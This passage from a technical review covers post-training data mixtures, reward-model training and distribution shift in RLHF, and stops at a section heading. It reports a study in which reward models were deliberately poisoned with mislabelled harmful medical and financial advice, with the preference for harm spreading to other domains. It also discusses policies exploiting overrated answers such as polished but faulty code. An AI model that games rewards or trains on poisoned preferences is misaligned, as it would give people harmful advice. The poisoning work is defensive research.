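Meta took an extreme position on mixing when it set aside millions of third-party SFT examples, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes. Its developers found many of them too poor or too uniform, especially for dialogue. They paid vendors' annotators to write new examples and stopped at 27,540. *Llama 2* reports that results "notably improved". The switch changed the data's source, size, quality and style at once, so the result supports using carefully written chat data but doesn't show that academic data did any harm.

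Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), returned to a broad mixture. Lambert and colleagues first built a separate mixture for each skill, to estimate how well a model could do at it, and then combined them. They kept adding and removing datasets to improve the weakest skills. For real requests, they used WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's models, instead of ShareGPT, whose users had not agreed to the use of their conversations for training.

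Ai2 later adapted this recipe for its own base models. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) applied Tülu 3's practices with a focus on permissively licensed data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a larger successor called Dolci Instruct. The table groups the SFT examples in Tülu 3 and Dolci Instruct by type.

| Kind of data | Tülu 3 (939,344 examples) | Dolci Instruct (2,152,112 examples) |
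|---|---|---|
| Real users' requests (WildChat) | 10.6% | 14.1% |
| FLAN | 9.6% | 4.2% |
| Math | 35.6% | 12.5% |
| Programming | 15.1% | 15.3% |
| Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning | – | 21.9% |
| Tool use | – | 10.6% |
| Safety | 11.8% | 5.1% |
| Instructions with checkable constraints, such as a word limit | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Multilingual (Aya) | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| Other | 3.4% | 5.4% |

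Tülu 3 and Dolci Instruct each contain about 90,000 FLAN examples, so FLAN's share is smaller in Dolci Instruct only because the rest of that mixture is larger. Neither FLAN nor WildChat dominates either mixture. Much of the remaining data is synthetic, meaning that language models wrote the prompts, the answers or both to teach a particular skill. FLAN probably supplies a far smaller share of the answer tokens than of the examples. If its answers average 31 tokens and all the others average 300, it supplies about 1% of the answer tokens in Tülu 3 and 0.5% in Dolci Instruct.

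Lambert and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B with one data source left out at a time to see what each contributed. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected win rates, and IFEval tests whether a model obeys checkable constraints. The persona data are problems that GPT-4o wrote from the viewpoints of people described to it.

| Data left out | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH | IFEval | Average of 12 tests |
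|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 62.1 | 67.9 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 60.1 |
| WildChat | 7.5 | 61.0 | 65.6 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 58.9 |
| Math | 12.0 | 62.2 | 68.9 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 58.2 |
| Persona | 13.5 | 62.4 | 68.3 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 58.6 |
| Safety | 12.4 | 62.0 | 68.3 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 58.0 |

Leaving out a type of data mostly hurt performance in the matching domain. Leaving out math data lowered math scores, leaving out persona data lowered IFEval scores, and leaving out WildChat cut the win rate by about 40%. WildChat also seems to have helped slightly on most benchmarks. Some of that gain may come from the amount of data, since leaving out WildChat made the mixture a tenth smaller and average scores rose with mixture size.

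Small differences in the average can come from the random seed alone. Lambert and colleagues trained the 8B model on the full mixture with five seeds, which gave averages between 59.8 and 60.1, and the table compares the best of these with the reduced mixtures. The drops of 1.2 to 2.1 points still exceed this variation. At 70B, however, three seeds ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, so a difference found in a single leave-out run at that size could easily be due to chance.

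The experiment did not test the mixture without FLAN. It therefore shows that real users' requests help a mixture that includes academic data, but not whether the academic data was worth including.

### What Olmo 3 found when it added sources

Ai2's tests for Dolci Instruct included FLAN, but the researchers added sources instead of removing them. They trained OLMo 2 on a base mix of 100,000 examples, then on the same mix plus up to 100,000 examples of one kind.

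| Data added | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 50.0 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 61.7 | 29.0 |
| WildChat | 19.2 | 51.9 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 59.7 | 30.9 |
| FLAN | 5.8 | 51.9 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 60.3 | 30.3 |
| Math | 5.4 | 49.9 | 23.9 | 39.7 | 54.0 | 29.3 |
| Checkable constraints | 5.5 | 51.4 | 24.7 | 42.2 | 74.1 | 30.7 |

WildChat more than tripled the win rate, while FLAN did not change it. FLAN gave the largest gain on BIG-Bench Hard, where math and constraint data lowered the score. WildChat and FLAN raised MMLU scores by the same amount, so FLAN had no advantage over WildChat on exam questions. This agrees with the weak results for academic data on newer base models.

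These numbers are the best evidence, though not conclusive, that a developer can add academic data to a modern mixture without hurting chat. The base mix grew out of OLMo 2's data and probably already contained some FLAN and WildChat, so the tests measure the effect of adding more of each. No run in the table added both, and each addition also lengthened training. WildChat's gain may also depend on the strong models that wrote its answers. For Dolci Instruct, Ai2 replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

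A parallel experiment on reasoning models suggests that many kinds of assistant data can provide part of WildChat's benefit when a mixture has almost no ordinary requests. With a base mix of 100,000 long reasoning examples, the AlpacaEval score was 19.0. Adding WildChat and Open Assistant raised it to 38.5, while adding constraint data instead raised it to 34.2, safety data to 33.0 and multilingual data to 30.2.

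Ai2 kept at least some of every dataset in these reasoning tests because each helped on at least one benchmark. This is a weak criterion, because with nine benchmarks even a useless dataset would probably improve one by chance.

Much of the final win rate comes after SFT. Both recipes continue with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 33.5 for Tülu 3 8B, and from 21.8 to 43.3 for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B. WildChat supplied 24% of the prompts in Tülu 3's DPO pool and 12% in Olmo 3's. Neither project reports whether leaving WildChat out of SFT would still matter after DPO, so the SFT tests may exaggerate its effect on the finished model.

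Matching the prompts to a skill was less reliable in DPO. In Olmo 3, programming scores fell when programming prompts made up half of the preference data. Olmo 3 explains that the contrast between the two answers, which the model learns from, varies by domain. The team eventually compared nine hand-made mixtures with near-uniform sampling and kept the one that scored best.

### Open recipes in 2026

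Several 2026 projects reuse these mixtures, so the balance Ai2 chose in 2024 and 2025 has spread to models with quite different designs. This makes the models easier to compare, but it adds no evidence that the proportions are right. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement (2025) had already reported a 32-billion-parameter model made with the 7B Instruct recipe. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) tests a new architecture with Dolci Instruct's SFT and DPO data unchanged. *Puro-2B* (2026), which aims to train a small model for about $5,000, uses the English part of a version of the Tülu 3 mixture.

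Other recipes contain no real users' requests. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) samples 200,000 conversations from Nvidia's open Nemotron data. Half are synthetic chats that imitate a broad range of user prompts in several languages, a quarter are academic-style multiple-choice science questions, and a quarter are programming tasks built from reported software issues. The paper uses this mix to give its experimental models general abilities and does not test the proportions.

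Some developers now use small trial runs to set the proportions. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes runs on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which the team used to fit curves showing how each category of data affects performance. The resulting SFT has a diverse first stage and a second stage with much more math and code. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar method to midtraining, a stage between pretraining and SFT. Each trial takes half its data from an established mixture and half from the new source, which can show whether the new source damages an existing skill. Such trials take little compute, but the best proportions for a small model may not suit a large one.

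Model size may also limit how many skills a mixture can improve at once. In SFT experiments on Qwen3-8B, *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) found a conflict between flexible reasoning and tasks that need an exact format, such as programming. It attributes the conflict to the model's limited capacity and leaves open whether larger models have the same problem. Wang and colleagues' 2023 results suggest that larger models may have it to a lesser degree, since a 65-billion-parameter model trained on ShareGPT alone nearly matched the average of one trained on the mixture.

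For very small models, academic data may teach little beyond the answer format. *It's All Training* (2026) tested two 600-million-parameter models that had been pretrained on web data and could not produce valid multiple-choice answers. After tuning on 99,679 chats and 39,852 training questions for MMLU (29% of the examples), both models scored at chance on MMLU (24.0% and 25.6%, where guessing gives 25%).

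## How data domain affects reward-model training

Developers make a reward model by training an existing language model, which may already have had SFT, on preference data. Domain can therefore matter in both the starting model's training data and the preference data, but the evidence about the preference data is much stronger.

### The pairwise loss

To turn a language model into a reward model, developers replace the part that predicts the next token with a vector of weights $w$. The score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

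$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y)$$

where $h(x, y)$ is the model's internal representation at the last token of the answer. Each training example contains a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same prompt, and the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Guessing gets 50%.

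The gradient of the loss with respect to $d$, the better answer's score minus the worse one's, has magnitude $1 - \sigma(d)$. This is 0.88 when $d = -2$ but only 0.12 when $d = 2$, so the model learns little from a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. If the better answer in a dataset is nearly always the longer one, a model could reach a low loss by scoring length, and further training would then do little to make it learn anything else. It would fail on data in which the shorter answers are better.

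The starting checkpoint determines $h$ before this training begins. The preference data determine which differences between answers the model learns to reward.

### What the starting checkpoint contributes

InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model started from a version of GPT-3 tuned on academic datasets, including BoolQ, DROP and QuAC. Ouyang and colleagues say they used this starting point mostly for historical reasons and found similar results starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model. They give no figures, so the results could have differed by a few points.

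In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) found that SFT could do some harm. They started reward models from LLaMA 7B and from Alpaca 7B, which is LLaMA after SFT on the Alpaca data. They trained both on about 91,000 general preference pairs and then on pairs from one of four domains, such as business or entertainment. The models started from LLaMA averaged 83.1% on the domain tests, and those started from Alpaca averaged 80.4%. Without the general pairs, both averaged 77.9%.

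Cheng and colleagues suspect that Alpaca had overfitted to its SFT data. The questions in the domain tests came from Alpaca's own SFT set, but this familiarity did not help it. On two other test sets, though, the reward model initialized from Alpaca was clearly ahead early in preference training, before the one initialized from LLaMA caught up.

Newer post-trained models are better starting points for reward models than their base models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several descendants of Llama 3.1 8B on the same small preference dataset, HelpSteer2. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, which has about 3,000 response pairs.

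| Starting model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3, final | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |

SFT raised the average by 11.3 points, mostly by improving scores on safety and the hard chat pairs, where the pretrained starting point barely beat guessing. The later stages then lowered the average by 4 points. Reasoning fell most, even though Tülu 3's last stage trains the model on math. Ahrabian and colleagues point out that 69% of the reasoning pairs are about code, which may partly explain the drop.

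In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with far more preference data, about 350,000 pairs. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them from unreleased conversations between people and chat models. In five of its six categories, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. One of these, "Focus", tests whether the model prefers on-topic answers. The sixth, "Ties", uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and checks whether the model scores every right answer above every wrong one, without large gaps among the right ones.

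| Starting model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT and DPO | 75.2 | 38.8 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 76.4 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
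| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained only | 69.9 | 36.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 |

Every reward model trained from a post-trained model had a higher average score than the one trained from its pretrained version. Safety and focus improved for the Llama models, which agrees with Ahrabian and colleagues' results on safety and hard chat. Both Instruct models gained 8 points on precise instructions and more on ties. Math skill depended more on the model family, and both Qwen-based reward models scored higher than every Llama-based one. Qwen's safety score, however, fell by 3 points with post-training.

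Some of these differences are too small to trust. The math score is based on 183 prompts and the precise-instruction score on 160, so each has a margin of error of about 7 points. The table also shows the best run for each starting model, and Malik and colleagues did most of their early tuning on the Tülu SFT model, which may inflate its scores.

The same SFT checkpoint gained 11.3 points over its base in one study and 3.3 in the other. The studies used different benchmarks, but the amount of preference data may also matter. A reward model trained on 350,000 pairs can learn from them much of what SFT would have taught it, while one trained on a small dataset depends more on its earlier training. Alpaca's early lead, which disappeared with more training, fits this explanation. If it is right, developers with few preference pairs would benefit most from starting with a well-tuned model.

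None of these comparisons isolates the effect of using academic rather than chat SFT data. InstructGPT's comes closest, because one reward model started from a model tuned on academic data and another from a model tuned on labellers' answers, but the paper gives no numbers for it. Tülu 3's SFT data mix academic data (FLAN) with chat data (WildChat), and Alpaca's are synthetic. A direct test would tune one copy of a base model on academic data and another on chat data, with equal numbers of answer tokens, and then train a reward model from each on the same preference pairs.

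Until someone runs that test, comparing model families is probably a better use of time than worrying about the SFT mix. Among 40 chat models that Ahrabian and colleagues tried, the best one of a given size beat the Llama 3 model of similar size by 3% to 14%.

The starting model also affects which chat models' answers a reward model ranks higher. Malik and colleagues had their reward models rank eight chat models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on a given model family ranked that family's answers slightly higher than the other reward models did. A reward model built on Qwen may therefore slightly overrate a Qwen policy's answers.

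### What the preference data contribute

Malik and colleagues also varied the preference data while keeping the starting model fixed. The Tülu mix has 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged, with prompts from many sources. The Skywork mix has 80,000 pairs selected from existing preference datasets. The table shows the best reward models that started from the Tülu 3 8B SFT model.

| Preference data | Factuality | Safety | Focus | Average of all six categories |
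|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mix | 74.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 63.5 |
| Skywork mix | 62.9 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 66.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 68.2 |

This pattern held across five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each one, the Tülu mix gave a factuality score 8 to 13 points higher than the Skywork mix did, and the Skywork mix gave a focus score 7 to 22 points higher. By comparison, switching between the seven starting models in the earlier table, with the same preference data, changed factuality by at most 6.5 points. For ties, however, the starting model mattered more.

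Combining the two mixes gave the best average score from every starting point and kept most of each mix's strengths. Using only part of either mix made results worse. The mixes differ in prompts, answers, judges and size, so the experiment can't show which difference makes one better for factuality and the other better for focus.

### Prompt shift and response shift

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways the data a reward model scores can differ from its training data. In a prompt shift, the prompts change, for example from summarizing forum posts to summarizing news. In a response shift, the prompts stay the same but a different model writes the responses. Reinforcement learning produces a response shift even if the prompts match those used in training, because the policy's responses change as it learns.

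Their paper compares ordinary reward models with the scores implied by DPO. A model trained with DPO has no separate reward model, but its probabilities can serve as one:

$$r_{\text{DPO}}(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO, and $\beta$ is a constant. An answer scores well if training made it more probable.

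To test prompt shift, Lin and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The same labellers judged both. To test response shift, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 judged. The ordinary reward model was more accurate than the DPO scores in both tests, but Lin and colleagues plot the accuracies without giving exact figures. The prompt test also changes the responses somewhat, because summaries of news stories read differently from summaries of Reddit posts.

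They do give exact figures for mixed shifts, where prompts, answers and often judges all change. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary reward models trained from Gemma 2B. HH is Anthropic's set of helpful and harmless conversations, and Arena contains votes from Chatbot Arena. None of the models were trained on the last three datasets.

| Training data | UltraFeedback | HH | Arena | WebGPT | Summaries | Nectar |
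|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7 | 58.0 | 74.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 69.7 |
| HH | 63.9 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 59.5 | 55.2 | 68.9 |
| Arena | 66.2 | 54.2 | 74.1 | 59.1 | 58.7 | 67.8 |

Some datasets are harder than others, so the fairest way to measure the effect of a mismatch between training and test data is to compare scores within a column. On HH, models trained on other datasets scored 12 to 16 points lower than the one trained on HH. On UltraFeedback, the gap was 11 to 14 points. But on Arena, the model trained on UltraFeedback did as well as the one trained on Arena.

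UltraFeedback's size probably helps, since it has about 340,000 pairs and Arena has 22,000. Its prompts are also varied, coming from FLAN, ShareGPT and several other sources. A reward model trained on preference data with academic prompts can therefore still judge ordinary chat, at least if the data includes plenty of other prompts too. The comparison doesn't show whether the FLAN prompts themselves helped.

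Lin and colleagues ran the same tests with Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Across the three base models, the ordinary reward models were 3.4 to 14.2 points less accurate on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones, and the DPO scores were 7.5 to 18.5 points less accurate. The two methods were about equally accurate on familiar data, so a developer who tested only on that data would see no reason to prefer one over the other.

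The difference also affected further training. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for two more rounds of DPO, labeling new answers with either the ordinary reward model's scores or the DPO scores. The length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the reward model's scores and to 11.1% with the DPO scores.

A reward model can lose less accuracy from a change of labellers than from a change of dataset. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the rankings of some of InstructGPT's labellers and tested them on the rankings of others. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training data and 69.6% for the rest. But all of these labellers had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so a different group might disagree more.

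### Transfer between datasets with the same aim

The datasets in the Gemma table have different aims, so some loss is unsurprising. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer among three datasets about helpfulness and, separately, among three about harmlessness. In its experiments, a small reward model labels preference pairs, and a larger model learns from those labels in the hope that it will become more accurate than the small one.

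The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama student model trained on helpfulness data from HelpSteer3. Each number is the student's accuracy minus its teacher's, in points.

| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pairwise loss | +1.7 | +1.5 | +4.8 |
| With a term that rewards confident predictions | −2.1 | +8.1 | +7.6 |
| With anchoring | +3.6 | +8.2 | +7.9 |

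A developer who tested only on HelpSteer3 would choose the plain loss over the confidence term and get a reward model that transfers worse. Anchoring, Le and colleagues' own method, adds a penalty when the model's internal representations of the answers drift from those of the starting model. The penalty is meant to keep training from overwriting general knowledge with features of one dataset. Anchoring had the best or equal-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons and added about 14% to the training time. It does not fix every mismatch, since a Qwen model that learned from HelpSteer3 with anchoring was still 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

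Le and colleagues also compare their students with large models trained on the datasets' original labels. On unfamiliar datasets, the plain student fell 6.4 points short on average, and they attribute 1.15 of those points to the teacher's weak labels. The other 5.2 points come from training on a different dataset. In the Gemma table, the gap from training on a different dataset averages about 10 points on the first three test sets. Le and colleagues' gap may be smaller because their models are larger or because their datasets share an aim. They acknowledge that their datasets differ in prompts, answer styles and annotation rules at once, so the 5.2 points can't be divided among these differences.

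A developer may still want a reward model for one domain. When Cheng and colleagues trained general reward models on pairs from a single domain, the models lost some of their accuracy on general preferences. Two changes reduced this loss:

- They added the SFT loss on the preferred answers to the pairwise loss, with a weight of 0.1. Average accuracy on the domain tests barely changed, from 83.1% to 82.9%.
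- They used more varied general preference data before the domain data. Average accuracy on the domain tests fell slightly more, to 82.2%.

### When the right answer depends on the reader

In Cheng and colleagues' domain data, every question has several answers, which ChatGPT wrote in the roles of a researcher, a manager, a poet and a talk-show host. For the same question, the poet's answer is correct in the literature set and wrong in the business set. No single reward model can get both right unless the prompt makes clear what the user wants.

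*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can use such information. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote four versions of the request, each suited to one of the answers. For a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", for example, one version is a request for a precise legal definition, and another is a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Because the four answers stay the same, a reward model has to change its ranking when the request changes.

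Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of 24 reward models at comparing pairs of answers, scoring 70.0%. It ranked the intended answer first among four answers 49.2% of the time, just below the best result of 49.3%. The same model averages 78.4% on RewardBench 2, where the wrong answers are usually objectively flawed. Reward models are thus much better at recognizing a bad answer than at telling which good answer suits a particular user.

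Rewording a request also changed how the Skywork model ranked answers. Zhou and Li wrote each request in three ways that meant the same thing, and the model ranked the four answers identically only 58% of the time. This measures sensitivity to prompts more cleanly than most tests do, because the answers and the intended preference stayed the same. Some of the changes may be swaps between nearly tied answers.

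The results by subject suggest that style matters in every domain. The Skywork model's pairwise accuracy was 73% on chat and safety, 68% on writing and 66% on reasoning. DPO scores again did badly, with the Tülu 3 DPO model reaching 55.4%, not far above guessing, compared with 62.7% for a reward model from the same family.

Language models wrote all the requests and answers in *RMGAP*, so real users may express their preferences more or less clearly than those requests do. Its practical lesson is still that general preference data will not reliably teach a reward model a particular style, even if the prompt asks for it. Developers whose users want a particular style should include preference pairs in which both answers are good but only one has that style.

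### How the effects of narrow data can spread

Narrow preference data can also change a reward model's judgments far outside the data's domain. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained two strong reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice. Each pair had one sound answer and one plausible but harmful answer, and they deliberately labelled the harmful one as preferred. For example, one harmful answer was that a parent whose two-year-old has just had a first seizure usually doesn't need to rush to an emergency department.

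They then tested the models on advice in eight domains, including law, sports, careers and relationships. After medical training, the Llama-based reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 86.0% of pairs in the seven non-medical domains, up from 0%. After financial training, the share rose to 97.3% in the seven non-financial domains. A different language model wrote the test pairs, so the reward model had not simply learned to recognize one writer's style.

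As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the same model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was preferred. The table compares the four versions. The open-ended questions include what the model would do as ruler of the world and how to make money quickly.

| Measure | Original | Politeness | Harmful medical | Harmful financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers harmful advice, all eight domains | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
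| Prefers harmful answer, open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| Average lead of the sound advice, in points of reward | 37.1 | 3.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |

The preference for harm spread easily to other kinds of advice but less to open-ended questions, so the models seem to have learned something narrower than a general preference for harm. They also learned it from wrong labels. Ordinary data from a single domain would not normally reverse a reward model's judgments, and the politeness data mostly did not reverse them.

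But the politeness data shrank sound advice's average lead over harmful advice by 92%. The score formula helps explain how, since a reward is positive when the angle between $w$ and $h(x, y)$ is below 90 degrees and negative when it is above. In the original model, the angle averaged 77.9 degrees for sound advice and 92.8 for harmful advice. Politeness training reduced the gap to 1.2 degrees, with sound advice still at the smaller angle. Training on harmful data also brought the averages close together, but it left harmful advice with the smaller angle, by 1.0 to 1.4 degrees.

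The reward model's scores moved closer together before their order reversed. After 10 of 63 training steps on harmful data, most of the separation had gone, but the model still preferred harmful advice in less than a tenth of the pairs. Puri and Prakash did not show that this narrowing is necessary for the reversal, but the result suggests that a developer who trains a reward model on narrow data should check how far apart the scores are as well as their order.

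A general benchmark would probably not have revealed the problem. On RewardBench 2, the two harmful versions lost only about 5 points overall and 7 to 11 on safety, and both still scored higher overall than the study's other reward model did before tampering. Almost every result comes from a single training run, and both reward models come from the same developer. Puri and Prakash also did not train a chat model against the altered reward models, so they have not shown that it would learn to give harmful advice. In Malik and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment, a reward model's accuracy did not reliably predict how good the resulting policy was.

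## Matching the reward model to the prompts and policy in reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, the prompts may differ from those in the reward model's preference data, and the policy's answers keep changing. The reward model can therefore face a prompt shift and a response shift at once, and their effects compound.

### The prompt ratio and the answer ratio

Let $\rho_{\text{label}}(x)$ be the share of prompt $x$ in the preference data, and $\pi_{\text{label}}(y \mid x)$ the probability that the models behind those data give it answer $y$. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding quantities are $\rho(x)$ and $\pi(y \mid x)$. A given prompt and answer are then more common in reinforcement learning than in the preference data by a factor of

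$$\frac{\rho(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)\,\pi_{\text{label}}(y \mid x)} = \underbrace{\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}}_{\text{prompt ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{label}}(y \mid x)}}_{\text{answer ratio}}$$

Weighting each labelled example by this factor turns the reward model's average error on the preference data into its average error in reinforcement learning.

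In an invented example, a reward model gets 5% of chat comparisons and 30% of code comparisons wrong.

| Type of prompt | Error | Share of labelled prompts | Share of reinforcement-learning prompts | Prompt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5% | 95% | 60% | 0.63 |
| Code | 30% | 5% | 40% | 8 |
| **Average error** | | **6.25%** | **15%** | |

A developer who tests this model on held-out preference data will measure an error of 6.25%, but the same model will have an error of 15% in reinforcement learning.

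A change in the answers can make this worse. Suppose that 10% of the labelled code comparisons include a faulty program with polished comments. The reward model gets 75% of these wrong and 25% of the other code comparisons, which still averages 30%. If the policy learns that polish earns reward, the share of code comparisons that include such a program might grow to half. The error on code would then be 50%, and the average error 23%. These comparisons would have grown from 0.5% of the labels to 20% of the comparisons the reward model scores, a 40-fold increase, with a factor of 8 from the prompts and 5 from the answers.

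The prompt ratio stays the same unless the developer changes the prompts. The answer ratio grows during training, and this growth is harmful because the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{SFT}})$ over the policy's answers. If the SFT model wrote the answers in the preference data, this is the average logarithm of the answer ratio. The penalty therefore limits the answer ratio but not the prompt ratio.

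In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for three passes over the same prompts. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate kept rising, but its math score on GSM8K peaked after the first pass, and its IFEval score peaked about halfway through that pass. The reward model had learned from GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval, so a developer who watched only the win rate would have missed the declines in the other two scores.

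Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how much a mismatch can distort the average reward:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}[r^*]\,\big| \le C_{\text{prompt}} \; C_{\text{answer}} \; \sqrt{L}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward, $r^*$ is the true reward, and both averages are over the policy's answers. $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the preference data. $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is the root mean square of the prompt ratio over the preference data, and $C_{\text{answer}}$ is the same quantity for the answer ratio, computed on the single prompt that makes it largest.

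In the example, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is about 1.9. If every wrong score is off by 1 and the answers have not changed, the limit is $1.9 \times \sqrt{0.0625} \approx 0.47$, while the actual average error is 0.15. The limit is too loose to predict the error, but it shows that a mismatch in prompts can amplify a mismatch in answers. It gives no guarantee if some prompts or answers never occur in the preference data, because a ratio is then infinite. Sampling more prompts or answers does not reduce the average error, since it comes from the reward model.

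### RewardBench 2's reinforcement-learning runs

Malik and colleagues tested both kinds of mismatch with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. They trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with 17 reward models, always on prompts from the Tülu preference data. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. The comparison model, trained on the same preference data with DPO, scored 60.3.

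The table also shows how well the reward models did at a simpler job, picking the best of 16 answers from the starting policy. That column averages a different set of tasks, so its scores can't be compared with the scores after PPO.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, with Tülu pairs in the training data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
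| Built on Tülu 3, Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Deliberately bad, trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The nine matched reward models differed by 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differed by only 1.2. Once a reward model was reasonably good, further gains in its accuracy made little difference to the policy. Ivison and colleagues found much the same in 2024. When they replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, their policy's overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8.

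Mismatched reward models produced much worse policies. Policies trained with the Llama-based reward models averaged 55.6, which is 4.5 points below the matched average and only 1.5 above the starting point. Those trained with the Skywork-only reward models averaged 57.8, or 2.3 points below the matched average.

Some of the reward models can be compared more closely because they had the same training settings. With both sets of preference data, the Tülu-based reward model led to a score of 60.4, and the two Llama-based ones led to 54.5 and 55.8. Lineage therefore had a clear effect in this setup, even though Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. The gap persisted when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty.

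The evidence about prompts is weaker. With the same settings, the Skywork-only reward model led to a score of 58.5, only 1 to 2 points below the 59.5 to 60.4 from reward models trained on Tülu pairs. The Tülu pairs also include answers from the Tülu SFT model, which is the starting policy, so switching to Skywork pairs changed the answer ratio as well as the prompt ratio. It also changed the amount of data and the source of the preferences.

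Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model, which means training a reward model from their own SFT checkpoint.

### Why good rankings can still train a policy badly

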